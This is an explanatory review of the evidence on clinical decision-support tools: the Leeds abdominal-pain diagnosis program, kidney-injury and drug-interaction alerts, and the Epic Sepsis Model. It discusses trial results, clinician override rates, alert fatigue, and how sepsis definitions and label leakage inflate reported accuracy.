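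From January to December 1971, de Dombal's team ran the system on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The team entered the findings of the registrar (a mid-ranking doctor) and did not show the computer's answer to the clinical team, so this was an early silent trial.

The computer's most probable diagnosis was correct for 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 242, or 79.6%. Registrars were right in 77.0% of cases and house surgeons, the most junior doctors, in 72.2%. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer, so the comparison if anything favoured them. The computer classified 84 of the 85 appendicitis cases correctly. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the senior doctors. Nobody had acted on the computer's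 diagnoses, but doing so would apparently have prevented some needless operations.

The Leeds system did not keep its lead over doctors when it was tested elsewhere. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, compared with 65% for the doctors. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

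Such drops were common. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) pooled accuracy studies of many tools, both computer programs and simple scores. It compared them on the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool where it had been developed, as in the 1971 trial, than at an independent centre. It was also three times higher when developers evaluated their own tool, as they did in that trial.

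### The multicentre study of 1986

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, 1986) reports a study of the system in use by doctors. It covered 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres. The hospitals used small computers such as the Commodore PET, which compared each new patient with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The study compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 from the period after the system was introduced.

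| Measure | Baseline | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Unnecessary operations, patients with non-specific pain sent straight to surgical wards | 96 of 382 (25%) | 66 of 643 (10%) |
| Unnecessary operations, patients with non-specific pain who came through the emergency department | 228 of 2,411 (9.5%) | 399 of 7,161 (5.6%) |
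| Appendix already perforated at operation, patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Management errors that endangered the patient | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in perforations matters because appendicitis is more often fatal once the appendix bursts. Liu and colleagues cite death rates of 1.7% with a perforation and 0.3% without. Unnecessary operations fell at the same time. A surgeon can easily reduce perforations by operating on more people, or unnecessary operations by waiting longer, but a fall in both suggests better diagnosis.

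The mortality results are weaker evidence. The abstract reports a 22% fall in observed mortality, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34), as Adams and colleagues acknowledge.

Most of the comparison was between an earlier period and a later one, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed to all these results. Liu and colleagues say the eight centres used different protocols and designs, so Adams and colleagues had in effect run eight separate studies and should not have pooled them.

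Part of the gain in diagnostic accuracy also came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often. The study counted a missing diagnosis as wrong, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. If about two thirds of these additional diagnoses were right, this alone would explain about 8 of the 20 percentage points.

### Forms, feedback and the computer's share

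Doctors at hospitals that adopted the Leeds system had to complete a structured form, which reminded them to ask about each symptom and check each sign. Many also received regular feedback on how often their diagnoses had been right. Either the form or the feedback could improve a doctor's work even if the computer wasn't used.

Four of the centres in the 1986 study tried to separate these effects by dividing 112 doctors into groups. First diagnoses were correct in 45.7% of cases at baseline, 56.7% with forms alone and 64.8% with forms and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged 68% or more. Forms accounted for 11 points of the improvement and the computer for about 8 more. Adams and colleagues called it "facile" to credit the whole improvement to the computer, and thought the package had motivated inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

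de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam (1991), in *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care*, studied 12,506 patients at a London hospital and one in Yorkshire. Doctors again did better with forms and computer advice than with forms alone. But doctors who used the forms and had a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those who got advice on each patient. Much of what the computer offered was apparently something doctors could learn in advance.

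The best evidence comes from a 1992 randomized trial by Wellwood and colleagues. It was the only study of patient care that met the standards of Liu and colleagues, who recalculated some of its results. The trial assigned 40 doctors to four groups, and they saw 5,193 patients. The percentages below are shares of all patients in each group, so the perforation rates are much lower than the 1986 rates, which covered only people with appendicitis.

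| What doctors received | Patients | Admitted to hospital | Perforated appendix | Unnecessary operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,610 | 42.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 38.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Forms and computer | 986 | 38.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Forms, computer and monthly feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Forms cut admissions by four to five percentage points, and adding feedback meetings cut them by about four more. Adding the computer to the forms made no difference to admissions. Perforations and unnecessary operations were somewhat less common in all three groups that had help, but the whole trial had only 46 perforations, and the differences could be due to chance.

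The effect on diagnosis is less clear. Doctors recognised 28% of appendicitis cases at first sight without help, 42% using forms, and 48% using forms and the computer, so even with both aids they initially missed more than half. Liu and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant in one passage and not significant in another.

The trial may understate what the computer could do. Doctors with access to it used it for only half of the eligible patients, and its output was available before they made their diagnosis in just 39%. Wellwood and colleagues therefore measured the effect of offering computer advice to busy junior doctors. A hospital would get that effect in practice, but it is only weak evidence of how useful the advice was when doctors read it in time.

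Use tended to fall further once the novelty wore off. At one hospital, it fell from 64% of patients to 10%. In *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), Clyma and Lancaster followed seven health districts in north-west England that introduced the system on trial in 1987. After a year, only two still used it routinely. In the randomized trial, the computer took about five minutes per patient and the form about three. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based tool, although the range depends heavily on their assumptions.

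Sutton's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a review of the research up to then, found that the Leeds program was less accurate than clinicians, yet its introduction was associated with better care. This is the reverse of the usual problem, in which an accurate system does not help patients. Sutton attributed much of the effect to structured data collection and some to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those instead of on the computer. The later randomized trial mostly supports that advice for admissions. For diagnosis, the 1986 and 1991 studies suggest that the computer made a modest contribution. Nobody has shown that its advice reduced deaths.

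## Kidney-injury and drug-interaction alerts: rules that fire correctly

The Leeds program often named the wrong disease, so its results are weak evidence of how much correct advice would help. Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood, largely avoid this problem. Doctors define the condition by a rise in creatinine, so a rule that applies the definition to a patient's blood results is almost guaranteed to be correct. A trial of such an alert therefore tests fairly directly whether correct information helps.

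### The creatinine criteria

The usual criteria come from an international group called KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes). Either of two changes counts as acute kidney injury:

- Creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL (26.5 µmol/L) within 48 hours.
- Creatinine reaches 1.5 times its lowest value in the past seven days.

Suppose a woman recovering from a hip operation has a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL on Monday morning, 1.0 on Tuesday morning and 1.3 on Wednesday morning. The rise of 0.4 in 48 hours meets the first criterion, so the alert fires. The second criterion is not yet met, because 1.3 is only 1.44 times 0.9. If her creatinine had instead risen by 0.1 a day, reaching 1.3 on Friday, it would have met neither criterion and the alert would not have fired.

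A patient with acute kidney injury would probably feel no different, which is the main argument for an alert. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, report that about 15% of hospital patients have the condition and that fewer than half of those patients have it recorded in the EHR. Patients with kidney injury are nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital as other patients.

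The rule identified 6,030 patients in that trial, and only 11 turned out not to have kidney injury after the laboratory corrected a result, a PPV of 99.8%. The rule can still miss people whose creatinine is already high when they arrive. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, enrolled 180 patients who seemed free of kidney injury and later concluded that 22 had arrived with it, because their creatinine fell substantially over the following days.

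### Two trials of the alert alone

F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist, led the first randomized trial of kidney-injury alerts, at the University of Pennsylvania. The results appeared in 2015, when Britain's National Health Service was already moving towards similar alerts. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that the software paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist and included a link to the KDIGO guidelines. The trial assigned 1,201 patients to the alert and 1,192 to usual care.

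After seven days, the two groups did not differ in a combined measure of creatinine change, dialysis and death. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, clinicians who received alerts ordered no more creatinine tests and prescribed no fewer kidney-harming drugs. Some patients in the alert group got more specialist consultations and dialysis, but there was no sign that their care was better. Wilson's explanation, in Medical Xpress' *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (2015), was that the team had given clinicians a tool and "didn't teach them how to use it".

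The second trial ran from March 2018 to December 2019 at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. This time the alert was a pop-up in the EHR. It appeared whenever someone authorized to order treatment opened the patient's chart. Once that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, it did not reappear for 48 hours. It offered a set of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans to order, but no treatment. Staff attended talks about kidney injury beforehand that did not recommend any particular care. For patients in the comparison group, the software logged alerts without displaying them.

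Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had progressed to a higher stage of kidney injury, needed dialysis, or died. The relative risk was 1.02, with a plausible range from 0.93 to 1.13, so the alerts are unlikely to have reduced the risk by more than about 7%. Wilson and colleagues had considered a 20% reduction the minimum that would justify interrupting doctors.

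Clinicians noticed the pop-up. They recorded kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% in the other group, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% compared with 34.8%. Urine testing was about two percentage points more common in the alert group. The rate of kidney consultations was just under 24% in both groups.

### More deaths at two of the six hospitals

Overall, 8.9% of patients in each group died within 14 days, but the difference in death rates between the groups was not the same at the four teaching hospitals as at the two non-teaching hospitals.

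| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

If the alert had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one at the two non-teaching hospitals about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). That figure is valid only if the researchers had planned this comparison. Before alerts began at those two hospitals, they added a plan to check whether the effect varied between hospitals, but they chose to group hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results.

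Other evidence does suggest real harm. Two years before the trial, 8.6% of kidney-injury patients at those hospitals died within 14 days, the same as in the usual-care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start lowered the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the excess risk.

Wilson and colleagues couldn't find what caused the deaths. They suspected that extra fluid had overloaded some patients, but fluid orders, breathing rates and oxygen levels didn't explain them. Drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of the person who saw the alert and the number of other alerts didn't explain them either. They guessed that the pop-ups distracted staff from more important care, that larger hospitals had better safeguards against bad orders, or that doctors felt they had to do something, perhaps for legal reasons.

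They say the finding should generate hypotheses and that it is too early to blame non-teaching status. Yet they also write that their assumption of minimal risk, which had excused them from asking patients for consent, "proved incorrect". The evidence, 92 deaths and a grouping chosen afterwards, is too weak to support that claim, but it is still a good reason to test an alert before treating it as harmless.

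### Adding advice

The alerts in these trials may have failed because they didn't recommend any action. A doctor who learns that a patient's kidneys are failing still has to work out why and decide what to do. Several later trials added guidance on this to the alerts.

The simplest thing to add to a kidney-injury alert is the name of a drug to reconsider. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested alerts for patients with kidney injury who were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, certain blood-pressure drugs or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The trial had more than 5,000 participants. Clinicians stopped the drugs significantly more often after an alert, according to Zoler (2022) in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. *10 tips on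 how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts* adds that progression, dialysis and death became less common only among patients taking proton pump inhibitors. No international guideline covers stopping those drugs in kidney injury, so the alert may have prompted doctors to consider something they otherwise would not have. The result may also be luck, because with three drug groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

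*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 2,208 patients in Nanjing that combined the alert with a care bundle, a fixed set of recommended measures. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury more often and did more about it, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve.

Wilson's group then replaced the standard advice with individual advice. Wilson suspected that patients did badly partly because clinicians did not know which tests and treatments to start early, according to Newswise's *Yale study explores kidney team impact on acute injury care*. Aklilu, Menez and colleagues published the resulting trial, *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, in October 2024. The software alerted a physician and a pharmacist, who wrote recommendations for that patient within an hour.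 The trial assigned each patient to a group only after the recommendations were written. The note went into the record for half of the 4,003 patients and was withheld for the others.

This design measures how often clinicians would have taken the recommended actions anyway. They took 24.3% of the actions when they didn't see the recommendations and 33.8% when they did. With an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, the notes led to roughly one additional action for every three patients. Kidney injury progressed, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of the group with notes and 18.4% of the group without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

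Perhaps the advice came too late, since creatinine rises only after the kidneys have begun to fail. Churpek and colleagues tested this at the University of Chicago with a learned model that estimates the risk of kidney injury before creatinine meets the criteria. A high score led to a visit from a kidney specialist, who also spoke to the patient's doctors within six hours. The model selected high-risk patients as intended. Of the 180 patients, 16% developed moderate or severe kidney injury, compared with the 12% its developers had expected at that threshold. But 42% of the patients with early visits developed some kidney injury, compared with 36% of the others, and creatinine peaked at about the same level in both groups. Doctors fully followed only 41% of the specialists' early advice on drugs, fluids and blood pressure support, compared with 68% in the usual-care group, where specialists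 came only after a problem had appeared. The trial was large enough to detect only a large benefit.

Churpek and colleagues describe one recent trial that did succeed, BigpAK-2, published in 2025. It enrolled 1,180 surgical patients whose urine showed early signs of kidney stress. Moderate or severe kidney injury developed in 14.4% of those assigned to a KDIGO care bundle and 22.3% of those who received usual care. Staff completed the bundle for 47% of the first group and 5% of the second, a gap of 42 percentage points, compared with less than 10 in the trial of written recommendations.

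Adding a recommended action to an alert does not help much if clinicians mostly carry on as before. A larger change in care can prevent some kidney injury in patients who do not have it yet. For patients who already have it, an alert may achieve little even with perfect compliance, because doctors have no proven treatment for the condition as a whole.

Pooled results are a little more favourable to the alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found less progression of kidney injury and less use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, but also more dialysis and no reduction in deaths. Study design probably affects the results. Wilson's six-hospital report cites a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. It also cites a British stepped-wedge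 trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, in which patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die.

### How drug-interaction rules work

Drug-interaction alerts come from a table. Each row lists two drugs that can be harmful together, how severe the harm could be, how good the evidence is, and what to do, such as "avoid" or "monitor". When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against everything else the patient takes. If the patient already takes ten drugs, the software has ten new pairs to look up, so patients on many drugs set off many alerts.

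A drug-interaction rule can be correct about the drugs but not apply to the patient. Many systems check for any overlap between two drugs within a fixed number of days, so they may warn about a drug that has already left the patient's body. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024), a study at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, identifies these broad time windows as a source of false alerts. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* reports that most of one system's alerts were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient.

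The tables also differ from one another. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases and found that they differed more in the action they recommended than in how they rated severity or evidence. For the same prescription, a clinician could see advice to avoid the combination at one hospital and advice to monitor the patient at another.

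### What an override means

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts on average. The lowest override rate in any study was 55%.

Many overrides of drug-interaction alerts are reasonable. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did, they followed the alert's advice in about 60% of the overrides.

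Some doctors respond to an alert by monitoring the patient rather than changing the prescription. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* examined warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Within a week, staff had recorded the heart's electrical activity for most patients, but they changed the drugs for only 3 of 154, and all three had dangerously abnormal readings. Counting only changed prescriptions would give the alert a 2% success rate and leave out the monitoring.

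Estimates of how many overrides are inappropriate range from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, which is too wide to be much use. In an older American study, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers checked 496 overrides from 2009 to 2011 by the primary-care clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study that counted actual and potential drug injuries after overridden interaction alerts and found 11.4 per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones.

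### Alert fatigue

A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though people often treat it as proof. Alert fatigue is when a doctor has seen so many bad alerts that they stop reading them and reject correct ones too. A doctor who considers each of ten bad alerts and rejects them all has an override rate of 100% but no fatigue.

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined it measurably, as the number of alerts. They propose measuring it as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes.

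Clinicians' responses to drug-allergy alerts look like alert fatigue. In the 2023 data used in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts, which averaged 11 per patient. They overrode 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. The similar rates suggest habit, but one year of data can't show whether clinicians became less responsive over time, and some overrides may have been correct because many recorded allergies are wrong.

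Rarer and more specific alerts can hold clinicians' attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance varied much more by setting, from 96% in emergency care to 43% in rheumatology. Acceptance was only 40% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, perhaps because the doctor already knew the patient tolerated them.

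Timing also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appear when they open a chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". Wilson's kidney pop-up appeared at that moment. Still, fatigue is a poor explanation for the six-hospital trial's result, because the alert's effect did not change over time.

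### The trial of a nearly compulsory stop

If doctors dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can make them harder to dismiss. This works in the narrow sense that it stops more of the flagged prescriptions. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and mandatory alerts 97%.

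A randomized trial in Philadelphia, published in 2010, tested how a firmer alert affects patients. The alert warned against combining warfarin, an anticoagulant, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding when taken with it. Brian Strom, one of the researchers, called this one of the very few interactions "shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, so the rule was about as sound as interaction rules get. The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians to either usual practice or a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the second drug unless the prescriber called the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*.

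Clinicians gave up the order, meaning they did not re-enter it within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 hard stops (57.2%). In the comparison group, the figure was 20 of 148 (13.5%). But four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately got it late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously effective that withholding it from a comparison group would be unethical.

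At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway. The stop therefore prevented about 85 more, with one treatment delayed for every 21 or so orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding, which can't be determined from a count of prescriptions. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, some of them for good reason.

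Recent reviews disagree about whether prescribing alerts help patients. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies and better patient outcomes in 7 of the 10 that measured them. The count covers many kinds of prescribing alert, mixes randomized and non-randomized studies, and weights small and large studies equally. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, looked only at interaction alerts and pooled eight studies, seven of them randomized, with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired prescribing change. The odds ratio for the harmful interactions themselves was 0.86, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 1.34. The pooled result is the better guide to interaction alerts,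 and it is consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm.

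## The Epic Sepsis Model: what a high accuracy score hides

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs. Unlike acute kidney injury, it has no single defining test. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves the odds of survival, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Many get that warning from the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned model that Epic supplies with its EHR. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as possibly the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

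Published AUROCs for the model's two versions range from 0.47 to 0.94. Much of that spread comes from how researchers defined sepsis and which of the model's scores they counted.

### A condition with no exact starting time

The early symptoms of sepsis are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), says it can be very hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

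Researchers still need a starting time for sepsis, because without one they can't tell whether a warning came early. Most use a definition called Sepsis-3, and a computer applying it to hospital records checks for two things. First, a clinician must have suspected an infection, which the computer infers from orders for antibiotics and for a culture (a test that grows bacteria from blood or another body fluid). Second, the patient's organ function must have worsened, shown by a rise of at least two points in a score called SOFA.

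Suppose a woman's blood pressure starts to fall at noon. A doctor orders cultures and antibiotics at three, and at five a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, which brings the rise in her SOFA score to two points. Some studies would record the onset at five, when she first met all the criteria, and others at three, when the doctor acted. The illness may have begun before noon. If nobody had suspected an infection and ordered the cultures and antibiotics, she would not count as a case.

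*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore still send its alert four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

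The number of cases also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They counted 5,832 cases with Sepsis-3, 3,881 with the definition used for public health surveillance, and 2,366 with one based on Medicare's hospital quality measure.

### Version 1 and its independent tests

Epic released version 1 of the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It is a penalized logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Epic fitted the weights to pooled data from three health care organizations, and the inputs included antibiotic orders. The software recalculated each patient's score,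 from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes, and Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). These included 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

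All but 183 of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics on time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between the two AUROCs to different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. In his view, Epic measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

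Patel and colleagues pooled the external validations of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65, but the figures for nine hospitals in one of those studies ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A good warning would also be most useful at those hospitals.

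Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Version 1 of the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

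### Repeating what clinicians already suspect

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, and in its training data they often accompanied sepsis, so the patient's score jumps at 2:15. At 3:00, a blood result completes the official criteria for sepsis. A study that includes every score before 3:00 will count this as a correct warning 45 minutes early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert. This problem is called label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

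Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for version 1. They calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time using the highest score from a different part of the stay.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
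| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure prediction. The second row shows the usual way to test such a model. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The third row covers only the time before anyone had visibly acted, and in that period the model ranked patients no better than chance.

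Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because sepsis is also harder to predict early, when the record holds less information. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while version 1's fell by 0.15, so perhaps a third or more of version 1's drop came from its dependence on clinicians' orders.

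### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents showed that Epic had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it.

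The new model consists of gradient-boosted trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether the pulse is above 110, that ends in a small adjustment to the score. The software builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations that a simple weighted sum misses, such as a low temperature that matters mainly in older patients. Epic started with 900 candidate variables, and the final model has 66 inputs (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

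Version 2 also gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. In local fitting, a hospital refits the model to its own past patients. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits for this. Dutta and colleagues used about 250,000.

By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. But more than 100 organizations were still using version 1, so its weaknesses still matter.

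### The four-system validation

In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues published the largest test of version 2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 227,091 visits at four US health systems, each of which had fitted the model locally. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

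| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC for sepsis in the next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Evaluations per true case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
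| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 on every measure at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%.

One hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

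At Michigan's threshold, the model would flag about 6,100 of 32,642 stays. Around 800 of those patients would have sepsis and 5,300 would not.

### Easy patients raise the AUROC

AUROC depends heavily on the comparison group. Someone who comes to an emergency department with a sprained ankle will get a very low sepsis score, and including many such patients raises the AUROC because they are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. In the Massachusetts data, 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, who are much harder to tell apart.

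The same effect probably explains some of the variation in the four-system study. MetroHealth, where half of visits lasted about five hours or less, had the highest AUROC, and Michigan, where visits were typically much longer, had the lowest. Wong and colleagues suggest related reasons, including that patients at specialist referral hospitals have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission.

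For a ward doctor deciding which of twenty sick patients to see first, the AUROC on the ward is more relevant than the AUROC across all the hospital's patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC by setting for sepsis within eight hours of each score and got 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Sepsis in the next four hours

For the PPVs of 13% to 26%, a patient counts as correctly flagged if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. That may be enough for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, but a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs to know whether the patient has sepsis or is likely to develop it soon.

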